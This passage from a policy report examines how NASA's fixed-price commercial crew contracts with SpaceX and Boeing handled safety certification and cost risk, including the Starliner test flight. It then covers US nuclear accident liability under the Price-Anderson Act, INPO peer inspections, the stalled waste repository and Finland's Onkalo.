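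NASA had paid Russia an average of $55.4 million a seat since 2006, and $86 million for the most expensive ones. SpaceX roughly matched Russia's average price, while Boeing charged more than Russia ever had. But the per-seat estimates for the two companies leave out what NASA paid them for development. Dividing each full contract by 24 seats gives $104 million a seat for SpaceX and $179 million for Boeing.

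SpaceX and Boeing had the same customer, job, safety rules and deadline, but different starting points. SpaceX was adapting a capsule and rocket that it already used for cargo, whereas Boeing had a reliable rocket but a new capsule. With only two firms to compare, we can't separate the effect of SpaceX's head start from that of better management.

SpaceX had serious problems too. In April 2019, a Crew Dragon that had returned safely from the station the month before exploded in a ground test. The same month, three parachutes failed in a drop test. In November 2019, the auditors did not expect NASA to certify either capsule before summer 2020, and it was unclear which would be certified first.

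### How NASA certifies a spacecraft

A 2010 law requires NASA to provide its own assurance that a commercial spacecraft is safe before government staff fly on it. NASA published its safety requirements in 2011. The company submits evidence that it meets each requirement, from analysis, inspection, tests or demonstrations, and explains how it has dealt with every hazard it can identify. NASA's engineers accept the evidence, ask for more, or grant an exception. They review the spacecraft's design and readiness before the first crewed test and hold a final review before regular missions begin.

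One requirement is that the chance of losing the crew should be no more than 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. Flying the capsule can't show that it meets this requirement, because a capsule five times as dangerous, with a 1-in-54 chance of killing its crew on each mission, would still have an 80% chance of completing 12 missions safely. NASA therefore has to rely heavily on tests, calculations and judgement. But according to the 2019 audit, NASA's risk estimates for the shuttle were often well below the actual failure rate, because engineers can't foresee many hazards while designing a vehicle.

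Some of NASA's hardest decisions are about when to allow exceptions to its requirements. Boeing's system for separating the capsule from its rocket had no backup, which broke NASA's rules, but NASA allowed it after deciding that Boeing had chosen the best available design. SpaceX's high-pressure tanks failed a strength requirement before its uncrewed test in 2019. NASA let the flight go ahead, although it knew that a tank bursting near the space station could destroy it. SpaceX later reduced the risk with better manufacturing and more tests.

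NASA also had too few people for this work. In 2019, the programme had about 360 staff, only slightly more than it had planned for certifying a single company. Managers had hoped to review the two capsules at different times, but both companies were late and needed reviews at the same time. In August 2019, NASA had 597 packages of evidence to process for Boeing's uncrewed test and 370 for SpaceX's crewed test.

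NASA was unusually well placed to check its suppliers. It had decades of experience with crewed flight, its own astronauts would be aboard, and it could refuse to buy. Most technologies with long-term risks have no customer like this. A buyer whose own staff are safe has much less reason to delay a purchase because it endangers other people.

### Starliner's test flights

Starliner first flew in December 2019, without a crew. Its clock was wrong, so it burned fuel at the wrong time and could not reach the station. Boeing repeated the test at its own expense in May 2022, and the capsule docked.

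Astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams launched on Starliner on 5 June 2024 for a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days. As they approached the station, thruster failures briefly left the capsule without full control over its position and orientation, as described in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*. The crew and ground controllers recovered control and docked. Helium, which pressurises the propulsion system, was also leaking.

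NASA spent the summer studying the flight data and testing thrusters on the ground in New Mexico. With its experts still divided, it sent Starliner home without its crew in September, 93 days after launch, NASA reports. Wilmore and Williams stayed on the station and returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

Starliner landed safely without them, but one safe landing does not show that NASA was too cautious.

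### What the investigators and auditors found

In February 2025, NASA appointed an independent team to investigate the Starliner test flight, and it published the team's report a year later. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that NASA's light-touch approach to the contract had given it too little insight into the capsule, and that the thrusters had operated outside their qualified limits. Muscaro (2026) reported in *NASA Blames Boeing, Agency Leaders for Botched Starliner Test Flight* that NASA's wish to keep two crew systems had influenced its discussions of risk.

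The investigators also described how NASA made decisions while the capsule was at the station. Scientific American reported that staff worried about how openly colleagues were sharing data. People outside Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program felt particularly excluded, and some said astronaut safety was less central than it might have been.

When the report was released, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman classified the flight as a "Type A mishap", the agency's most serious category. ClickOrlando (2026) reported that he said NASA should have done so from the start and blamed the delay on internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme. He accepted much of the responsibility on NASA's behalf because the agency had approved the vehicle and launched the crew. According to KQ2, he also said Starliner should not have carried astronauts when it did.

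In June 2026, the inspector general's auditors reached conclusions similar to Isaacman's criticism of Boeing and of earlier managers. Their agreement matters because one might discount criticism from Isaacman alone, as he was new to the job and had twice flown privately with SpaceX. The auditors found that Boeing's long experience of spaceflight and its use of some components that had already flown had made NASA overconfident, so NASA accepted Boeing's unrealistic schedules.

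The auditors' most useful finding is that NASA never fully analysed the failures that occurred in Boeing's flight simulator, because it did not use its limited right under the contract to see data from the simulator training. A better contract can give a buyer access to more data, but someone still has to ask for the data and have time to study them. The immigration service likewise had the legal power to enforce its detention contract but failed to do so.

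*NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) lists the auditors' six recommendations. They include withholding payments to Boeing until NASA certifies Starliner, and giving NASA access to companies' simulator tests of hardware and software changes. NASA agreed to all six.

Starliner's helium leaks and thruster failures remained unresolved in March 2026, and the auditors expected certification in 2027 at the earliest. *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a new plan that NASA and Boeing announced in September. Starliner will first fly without a crew to test changes that should keep its thrusters cooler. Boeing will then redesign the thruster valves, and astronauts will fly in 2028. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reports that the uncrewed flight is now due in January 2027.

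### Who bore the risks

The fixed-price contracts protected NASA from most of the extra development costs. By 2019, the programme was almost three years late, but the total cost of the contracts had risen by no more than 5%. Boeing bore the cost of its own mistakes, and *NASA's IG* (Zimmerman, 2026) puts its losses at more than $2 billion, about half the value of its original contract. Under a cost-plus contract, taxpayers would probably have paid most of that.

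But a fixed price also gives a company a reason to avoid expensive tests, because it must pay for them itself and they may delay its next payment. Suppose a $20 million test would reveal a fault, and fixing it would halve the risk of a fatal accident from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400 per flight. Over six flights, that prevents an expected 0.015 accidents. If an accident would cost the company $1 billion, the test is worth only $15 million to the company, so it will not run the test voluntarily. If the full cost to everyone, including the crew, would be $5 billion, the test is worth $75 million. A cost-plus contractor would run this test, but it would also run tests that were not worth the money.

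NASA saw signs of this problem. Its managers noted in a 2018 review that both companies were keeping their workforces small and were reluctant to make design changes. When NASA wanted more parachute tests, it added money to both contracts.

NASA can also use certification to get the tests it wants, by refusing to fly until the company has done them. But refusing hurts NASA too, because it needs a working service. It used or ordered 12 Soyuz seats for the period after 2017, when the American capsules should have been ready, for about $1 billion in total. Only part of that was extra spending, since the same seats would have cost about $300 million less at SpaceX's estimated price. The auditors also warned that if the delays left only one American or partner astronaut on the station, research there would fall from 1,786 hours to 143 over six months.

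These pressures made the fixed prices less binding. In 2016, NASA feared an 18-month gap in crew flights, partly because Boeing had completed a design review 13 months late. It agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million above the fixed prices for four missions, to cover the gap and to keep Boeing as a second supplier. It did not ask SpaceX for an offer, although SpaceX needed only 24 months to prepare a mission, compared with 32 for Boeing. The auditors judged $187 million of the extra payment unnecessary. They acknowledged the benefit of hindsight but found that NASA's own analysis at the time supported a cheaper plan.

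In 2018, NASA paid Boeing another $95 million to add a third astronaut to its crewed test flight and keep the crew at the station for six months. When Boeing finally flew the test, it carried two astronauts on what was meant to be a short visit. A fixed price limits what a company can charge for the agreed work, but NASA kept changing the work because it badly needed the flights.

### A second supplier

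Having two suppliers may have saved lives in 2024. NASA could send Starliner back without its crew because SpaceX could bring them home. Without Crew Dragon, NASA would have had to ask Russia for seats or accept the risk of flying the crew home in the damaged capsule.

Hiring two companies also protected NASA from its own misjudgement in 2014. NASA was overconfident in Boeing, and if it had hired only one company, it might well have chosen Boeing and would then still have no American crew service. The second contract looks expensive now only because we know which company succeeded.

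But a buyer can become too reluctant to lose its second supplier. NASA overpaid Boeing partly to keep it in the programme, and that reluctance later affected how managers discussed the danger to the crew. A second supplier makes it easier to reject an unsafe capsule only if the buyer is willing to do without that supplier.

For now, NASA depends on SpaceX. In a 2026 notice, NASA said it would buy up to six more flights without competition because SpaceX was the only company it had certified. It ordered the first three in September for $946 million, bringing SpaceX's total to 17 (The News International, *SpaceX secures three new NASA crew flights*, 2026). The whole contract is now worth $5.92 billion (Wall, *NASA awards SpaceX $946 million for 3 more astronaut missions*, 2026).

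| SpaceX price | Cost per flight | Cost per seat |
|---|---|---|
| First six flights (2019 estimate) | About $220 million | About $55 million |
| Five flights ordered in 2022 | $287 million | $72 million |
| Three flights ordered in 2026 | $315 million | $79 million |

The 2022 figures come from NASA's announcement of an order worth $1.44 billion. The price of a seat has risen by more than 40% since the first six flights, but inflation, which these figures don't adjust for, probably explains much of the rise. A seat still costs less than the auditors' estimate for Boeing. So there is no clear evidence that SpaceX has taken advantage of its position, although NASA can't know what SpaceX would have charged if it had faced a certified competitor. NASA has also paid SpaceX $17 million to bring forward flights that NASA had originally planned for Starliner.

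The risk of a long interruption is probably a bigger problem. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket launches Crew Dragon, SpaceX's cargo capsule and, for now, Northrop Grumman's Cygnus cargo craft. A serious fault in that rocket could stop American flights of both people and supplies. Starliner would help because it flies on a different rocket, the Atlas V. But the Atlas V is retiring, so NASA and Boeing will also have to certify Starliner on its successor, Vulcan.

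ISS Tracker's *NASA to add missions to SpaceX commercial crew contract* (2026) reports that NASA cut Boeing's firm order from six missions to four in November 2025 and made the last two optional. In September 2026, NASA said it planned to buy the fifth and sixth after all. The station is due to close around the end of 2030, so if Starliner begins carrying crews in 2028, NASA will get two or three years of the backup it started paying for in 2014. Whether that justifies the remaining cost depends partly on whether Starliner will have customers after the station closes.

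### Do fixed prices curb cost growth?

The broadest evidence on NASA's contracts comes from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. In *Do Firm-Fixed Price Contracts Curb Cost Growth?*, Sobel and Tibor (2022) compared 42 spacecraft built for NASA between 1999 and 2018, 28 under cost-plus contracts and 14 under fixed-price ones. The cost-plus spacecraft had 16% more cost growth between contract award and delivery than the fixed-price ones.

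The difference is modest and may overstate the effect of the contract type, because agencies tend to choose fixed prices for low-risk work, which would have smaller overruns under any contract. Cost growth stayed below 10% on only three of the 14 fixed-price spacecraft. Cost growth on fixed-price contracts had also risen sharply over the most recent decade, while growth on cost-plus contracts had fallen slightly.

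Fixed prices rose mainly because the agreed work changed. NASA added instruments or altered its requirements, and other parts of a mission arrived late. Some companies also wrongly assumed they could build a near copy of an earlier spacecraft. Sobel and Tibor add that NASA's missions are too important for the agency to let a supplier default, which is consistent with how it treated Boeing.

Cost-plus contracts can go much further wrong. In 2019, NASA hired the construction company Bechtel to build a launch tower for its Moon rocket for $383 million. By the time NASA stopped the work in February 2026, almost three years after the original delivery date, the contract had grown by 314% to almost $1.6 billion, according to Keith's *NASA OIG Does Cleanup On All The Artemis Changes*. A fixed price would have given Bechtel a stronger reason to control costs, but the company might also have quoted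 far more than $383 million or declined the job.

Sobel and Tibor recommend fixed prices for mature technology with stable requirements, and for experienced suppliers that can absorb a loss. Starliner seemed to meet several of these conditions, since Boeing was large and experienced and some of the components had flown before. But the capsule as a whole was new, and NASA was slower to notice problems with the design because it trusted Boeing.

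Critics of fixed prices also argue that they drive bidders away. This is plausible, since few companies could survive losing $2 billion on one project, but the evidence from NASA is mixed. When the agency sought new spacesuits as a fixed-price service, it received only two bids. One of the winners, Collins Aerospace, withdrew in 2024 because it could not meet the schedule, leaving a single supplier, according to NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026). Ex Terra JSC's *NASA OIG* reports that the auditors attributed the shortage of bids partly to NASA's requirement that each company offer suits for both the Moon and the station. A company able to make only one kind might not have bid under any type of contract.

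Despite its losses, Boeing has not yet left crewed spaceflight. It announced another uncrewed Starliner flight three months after Zimmerman predicted, in June 2026, that it would probably not pay for one. Boeing has some reason to continue, since NASA plans to order more missions and will help pay for upgrades and rocket certification.

Sobel and Tibor conclude that NASA should oversee fixed-price contracts more closely because the prices rarely stay fixed. That oversight requires engineers who understand the product well enough to challenge the company, and NASA's auditors warn that staff shortages may hinder the agency's work on Starliner. Some of NASA's apparent savings on commercial crew may therefore have come from too little oversight.

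## Nuclear power: accident liability, peer inspection and waste

NASA, as Starliner's customer, could inspect it and refuse to fly on it. The people who buy a nuclear power station's electricity can't inspect the station, and many of the people an accident would harm buy their electricity elsewhere. In the United States, Congress designed the scheme that would pay for an accident, and plant operators inspect one another alongside a federal regulator. The federal government promised to dispose of the waste, but 28 years after its deadline it has not started.

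### Why insurers would not cover a large accident

In the 1950s, the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, and the companies wanted insurance. Insurers usually set prices from past claims and spread the risk over many customers, but there were only a few reactors, they had almost no history, and one accident could damage thousands of homes and farms at once. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government research centre, estimated that the worst accident at a typical planned reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. American insurers together offered $60 million of cover per reactor, less than 1% of the estimated property damage.

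Electricity companies did not want to risk everything they owned on one reactor, and reactor equipment makers also feared lawsuits. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the US nuclear regulator (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), the law was meant to ensure that money would be available for victims and to remove an obstacle to private investment.

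Under the original act, insurers would pay the first $60 million of claims and the government up to $500 million more. Nobody was liable for anything above $560 million, which was 8% of Brookhaven's worst case. Congress later shifted the government's share to the industry. By 1982, there were 80 large reactors, and their operators were liable for up to $5 million per reactor after an accident. Together with $160 million of private insurance, this came to the same $560 million.

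### How the Price-Anderson Act works now

The owners of each site must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell, currently $500 million. If an accident does more damage than that to the public, the owners of every large reactor in the country share the excess equally, up to a limit. The sums below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses American reactors.)

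| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million per site |
| Charge after the accident | Owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | $158 million per reactor, $15.0 billion in total |
| 5% surcharge, if a court finds that more is needed | The same owners | $7.9 million per reactor, $0.75 billion in total |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount |

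The industry's liability therefore stops at about $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to consider further help above that, but did not specify in the act where the money would come from. Under current law, the NRC can extend this protection to new reactors until the end of 2065, and reactors that already have it keep it for as long as they operate.

Suppose an accident causes $4 billion of damage to the public. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and owners owe about $37 million for each of the 95 reactors. The charge is the same for the reactor that had the accident, so if its owner has no other reactors, it pays about 1% of the damage above $500 million, the same share as the judgement-proof firm in the earlier example. But the pool also gives every owner a reason to worry about accidents at other owners' plants.

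Victims of a very large accident might have to wait for their money. Operators don't have to pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full $158 million per reactor would take more than six years.

Congress made different rules for small reactors. A plant with six reactors of 120 megawatts each would count as one reactor, so it would owe up to $166 million after an accident instead of almost $1 billion. Reactors below 100 megawatts don't join the pool. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, which could operate with a single insurance policy of no more than $74 million. The government would pay for damage above the policy, up to a limit of $560 million, the same limit as in 1957. A set of small reactors may well be safer than one large one, but these rules move part of the risk back to taxpayers.

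The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is the largest test of the liability system so far. The insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They paid evacuated families' living expenses in advance and asked them to return any unspent money, and some did. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million, well within the layer covered by private insurance.

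The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors at one American site released radiation in the same way, the limit on liability would be $47.8 billion, because the pool would pay for each reactor separately. That would cover only about half of the damage at Fukushima. But Japanese law put no cap on the operator's liability, and the operator still could not pay without help from the government. Abolishing the American cap would give large companies more reason to be careful, but it would not ensure that they could pay for all the damage.

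### How much is the cap worth to the industry?

Without the cap, owners would have to buy more insurance or put more of their own money at risk. The saving is an implied subsidy. Let S(x) be the yearly probability that a reactor has an accident causing more than x dollars of damage, L the cap, and M the worst possible damage. Leaving aside an insurer's costs and profit, the yearly subsidy per reactor is

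expected damage above the cap = ∫ S(x) dx, from x = L to x = M

Too few large accidents have occurred for anyone to know S(x). Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated it. They inferred from insurance premiums how much damage insurers expected from smaller accidents, took the probability of the worst case from an NRC estimate, and fitted a smooth curve to both. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment with the same title, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and so had overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

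In *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office instead used the NRC's accident probabilities for a plant in Virginia and government estimates of the damage from an accident near Philadelphia.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell, after Congress raised the cap in 1988 | $22 million |
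| The $22 million after Heyes and Liston-Heyes's correction | $2.2 million to $5.5 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | $0.6 million |

(The estimates are in the prices of different years.)

The budget office's published figure is 40 times what its own estimates imply, and the office doesn't explain the difference. It says that an accident causing $500 billion of damage would happen about three times in 100 million years, which works out at $15,000 a year. Its broader conclusion does not depend on which figure is right, because it calculated that even $6 million a year would raise the cost of power from a new plant by only about 1%. On the same basis, Dubin and Rothwell's $22 million would add nearly 4%.

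Anthony Heyes later criticised his own estimate in the magazine *Regulation* (2002). He pointed out that he, Dubin and Rothwell had all assumed that insurers know the true risk and charge accordingly. He thought insurers were as ignorant as everybody else, which he called "symmetric ignorance", and he did not believe his estimate was closer to the truth than the one he had corrected.

A simple example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose each reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance every year of an accident causing more than $500 million of damage, and the worst possible accident costs $500 billion. The estimate then depends on how quickly larger accidents become less likely.

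| Each time the damage doubles, the chance of exceeding it falls by | Expected yearly damage above a $16 billion cap |
|---|---|
| 29% | $2.6 million |
| 50% | $170,000 |
| 75% | $1,500 |

Experience with small accidents can't tell us which row is closest to the truth.

Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, quotes a later article in which Rothwell concluded that the act had provided "no direct subsidy". He reasoned that an ordinary company doing dangerous work buys what insurance it can and goes bankrupt if the damage exceeds its insurance and assets. If a company had $5 billion of assets and $500 million of insurance, its victims could recover at most $5.5 billion without the act, but up to $16.3 billion under it.

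Heyes answers the denial by arguing that free insurance has value even if the owner never makes a claim. If the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. Both arguments are sound, but they compare the act with different things. Victims probably do better under the act than under ordinary bankruptcy law. The industry still does not pay the full cost of its risks, which matters when a government compares nuclear power with other sources of electricity.

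People also disagree about how much private insurers could cover today. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, notes that plant owners can buy far more insurance for their own property and lost business than the industry says is available for harm to others. This suggests that private insurers could cover more of that harm, although they may be more confident estimating the value of a power station than claims from a whole region.

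The cap matters less for safety than it might seem, because an accident also destroys the owner's plant. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, roughly 14 times what the insurers paid for claims and legal costs. But even a loss of several billion dollars is small compared with the damage the worst accident could cause. Heyes therefore concluded that preventing the worst accidents was mainly the regulator's job, though he doubted the regulator would do it well. Shavell's analysis also favours regulation in this situation.

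### Inspectors from other power stations

The accident at Three Mile Island began when a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there noticed in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

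A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own safety standards. In December 1979, electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. INPO collects fault reports from all of them and circulates the lessons. It also accredits their training programmes and inspects their plants.

An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. The team, made up of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other companies, spends about two weeks watching operators and maintenance crews at work. NRC inspectors check whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO's teams compare it with the best practice in the industry, so they can criticise a plant that has broken no rule. INPO's teams discuss their findings with the company's chief executive and rate the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

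INPO does not publish the ratings, but the chief executives learn each other's results at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face peers whose own businesses would suffer from an accident there.

The ratings also affect insurance. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring owners to insure each site for the cost of making it safe and cleaning it up, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry-owned mutual insurer, sells this cover. It requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when setting premiums. A company that left INPO would therefore have trouble meeting a federal requirement, even though no law obliges it to join.

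The companies that INPO inspects fund it jointly, so a company that dislikes its plant's rating can't hire a more lenient inspector. The companies that run the other plants also want the inspection to be thorough. Both facts weaken the usual reason to doubt an inspector funded by the companies it inspects.

INPO's secrecy is harder to defend. Operators are probably more willing to admit mistakes if newspapers and lawyers won't read about them. But people who live near a plant can't find out whether it has a poor rating or whether INPO is doing its job. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Legislators drafting AI auditing laws face the same choice between candour and public scrutiny.

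### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American plants became more reliable. In 1980, a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. Plants produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. These figures matter for safety because each sudden shutdown tests the safety equipment and the crew, but they do not measure the risk of a catastrophe.

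The risk of a meltdown at large American power reactors has probably fallen since Three Mile Island, although one accident is very little evidence. These reactors had operated for roughly 400 reactor-years before that accident, and have operated for about 4,600 since without another meltdown. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, the chance that a single meltdown would fall within the first 400 of those 5,000 reactor-years would be only 8%.

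The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO's first years in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to his main explanation, which is that after Three Mile Island, operators believed another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them. Good companies therefore had a selfish reason to help bad ones improve. They could share what they knew with little harm to their own business, because most had regional monopolies and did not compete for customers.

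Rees also thought that INPO needed the NRC behind it. In the 1980s, INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987, the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing letter about its management, and the two most senior executives soon left. Pressure from other companies had not been enough for years, but after the shutdown INPO's criticism carried weight because it came from within the industry.

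After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies, like nuclear operators, feared for their common reputation. They adopted a voluntary safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. The programme had no serious penalties and, in those years, no outside inspections, so a shared reputation alone does not seem to make companies careful.

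It is hard to tell how much of the improvement in nuclear power came from INPO, because so much else changed after 1979. The NRC required better training, clearer control rooms and new emergency plans. Operators also gained experience, and owners closed some of the weaker plants. Since every company joined INPO at the start, there is no group of American plants without it to use for comparison.

In the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave plant owners a stronger financial reason to avoid shutdowns. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that plants sold to companies in these markets became no less safe, and improved on some measures. Competition can't explain the progress of the 1980s, but it may explain some of what followed. INPO keeps its ratings secret, which may make it more effective but also makes its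 effectiveness hard to prove. With the ratings, researchers could test, for example, whether poorly rated plants later had more accidents.

Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented a near miss at Davis-Besse in 2002. Workers there found that years of leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC had considered ordering the plant to close for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002. Both sets of inspectors had some of the same information from the operator, so their mistakes were not independent.

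### The American waste deadline

Used reactor fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, far longer than any company or government has lasted. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the US Department of Energy was to start taking fuel from power stations by 31 January 1998 and bury it deep underground. In return, electricity customers would pay a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear power, or $8 million a year for a large reactor producing 8 billion kilowatt-hours annually.

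Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), an account of a congressional hearing, reports that power stations have produced more than 99,000 tons of used fuel and add about 2,000 tons a year. More than half of it has therefore accumulated since the deadline. The fuel is stored at 75 sites in 33 states, and about a quarter of the sites no longer have a working reactor. It is safe there for now, but somebody has to guard and maintain it indefinitely.

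The 1982 law called for a scientific search for two burial sites. In 1987, Congress ended the search early and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The other finalists were in Texas and Washington state, the home states of the two most powerful members of the House. Nevada had no nuclear power stations, and its residents had already lived through decades of nuclear weapons tests. In 2002, the state's governor vetoed the site, as the law allowed, and Congress overruled him.

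Nevada's scientific objections concerned water, which might corrode the containers and carry radioactive material away. Researchers found signs that rainwater moved through the mountain faster than expected. The department planned to protect the containers with titanium shields. It applied to the NRC for a licence in 2008, but two years later President Obama's administration tried to withdraw the application and closed the office in charge. According to the House committee's account, as Hill Heat presents it, this was "for policy not technical reasons".

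A court ordered the NRC to continue its review, and in 2015 the agency found that the plan met the safety requirements, including protection of the public for a million years. This finding was not final approval. Nevada and others had raised about 300 objections that the NRC had yet to hear, and the department still lacked rights to the land and water it needed. Congress has not paid for the rest of the process.

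Electricity companies sued the government for the cost of storing fuel that it should have taken away. The government has paid them $12.2 billion, and the department estimates that it may owe up to $44 billion more. The total could exceed the $51 billion in the fund that electricity customers built up for disposal. That fund can't be used to pay the damages, so taxpayers cover them through a permanent account that needs no vote in Congress. In 2013, a court ruled that the government could not keep charging customers for a disposal programme that it did not have. The department stopped collecting the fee, which had raised about $750 million a year, in 2014.

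This arrangement puts little pressure on anyone to act. The companies get compensation for the delay, and customers no longer pay the fee. By delaying, members of Congress avoid voting for a burial site that some state might strongly oppose, and they never have to vote for the damages.

The Yucca Mountain repository is still unfinished (Patteson, 2026, *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste*). In January 2026, the Department of Energy invited states to host "innovation campuses", which would make and reprocess nuclear fuel as well as dispose of waste. It has since signed preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana, Idaho and West Virginia, but none of them has yet agreed to be a host. The administration also needs support from Congress (Acharya, 2026, *Congress welcomes Trump's nuclear waste plan*). Nevada's senators are backing a bill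 to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently. Portuondo (2026), in *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*, describes the bill as in line with the White House's plan.

### Finland's repository at Onkalo

Finland has come much closer to burying its used fuel. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the government granted an operating licence for Onkalo, a repository on the island of Olkiluoto, 22 years after construction began. Onkalo is the world's first repository for used nuclear fuel to receive an operating licence.

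Posiva, a company owned by Finland's two nuclear operators, TVO and Fortum, built the Onkalo repository and will run it. According to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026), Posiva is responsible for carrying out the project safely, and its owners are responsible for making sure it has enough money. Construction has cost about €1 billion, and running the repository until it closes will cost a few times that. The operators set money aside for this in a state fund separate from the government's budget.

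Workers will seal the fuel in iron-and-copper canisters and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock. The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium, or about 3,300 canisters. Posiva plans to bury up to 60 canisters a year and expects to continue until the 2120s. Some scientists have argued that copper may corrode faster underground than the design assumes. The Finnish and Swedish regulators both examined the design and were satisfied that the canisters would be safe, but no experiment can test this over 100,000 years.

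Public authorities decided whether and where Posiva could build. Under Finnish law, the local council had to agree before the national government could approve the site, and nobody could overrule the council's refusal. The council of Eurajoki, the municipality that includes Olkiluoto, voted in favour in 2000, and parliament approved the decision in 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

The regulator, STUK, then checked Posiva's work. STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). The government asked for STUK's opinion on the operating licence by the end of 2023, but STUK did not give it until August 2026. The government extended the deadline several times instead of deciding without STUK's opinion.

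Posiva still can't bury any fuel until it finishes its tests and STUK inspects the facility again, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva has given no starting date. In 1983, the Finnish government planned for disposal to begin around 2020, so Finland is late too, though by much less than the United States.

### Why Finland got further

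Onkalo was partly a public project, so it does not show that a company alone can do what a government department could not. The Finnish state owns just over half of Fortum, and public bodies made the main decisions about the site and its safety. Finland also had an easier job than the United States. It has five reactors and far less waste. The people of Eurajoki had lived beside a nuclear power station since the 1970s, many of them worked there, and the municipality collected taxes from it. Nevada had no comparable reason to trust the industry or want its business.

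In the 1990s, a group of US electricity companies tried something closer to the Finnish arrangement. They formed Private Fuel Storage to build a temporary store for used fuel on the Skull Valley Goshute reservation in Utah. The tribe's leaders agreed, and the NRC granted a licence in 2006. But the state of Utah strongly opposed the plan, and the federal Interior Department refused permissions that the project needed, so the companies gave up in 2012 despite having the licence.

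Government ownership does not rule out success either. Since 1999, the Department of Energy has buried waste from nuclear weapons production in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico, where local leaders had wanted the project and its jobs. An underground release of radiation in 2014 closed the site for almost three years. The waste gives off much less heat than used reactor fuel, which makes it easier to bury, but it too must be isolated for thousands of years.

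Local consent seems to explain these cases better than ownership does. Host communities also agreed to Sweden's repository and to the site Canada chose in 2024, and in both countries the nuclear operators own the organisation in charge. In France, a public agency has applied to build a repository, so a project can advance without industry ownership. These are only a few cases, and communities that agree tend to have nuclear jobs already, so a government can't expect every community to agree.

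Finland's law also made delay more costly for the companies. They remain responsible for their spent fuel until the repository closes, and they can't export it. In the United States, the government contracted to take the companies' fuel and owed them damages when it did not. A firm that must keep paying for a problem has a reason to solve it, as long as the law prevents cheap and dangerous solutions.

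Even in Finland, that responsibility eventually passes to the state, which will take over the fuel once Posiva has filled and sealed the tunnels, because the danger will outlast the company. Posiva must keep the records the state will need, and it must give STUK an updated case for the repository's long-term safety within ten years, while the company still exists and can pay for changes.

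## Research on AI risk by charities, universities and firms before governments joined

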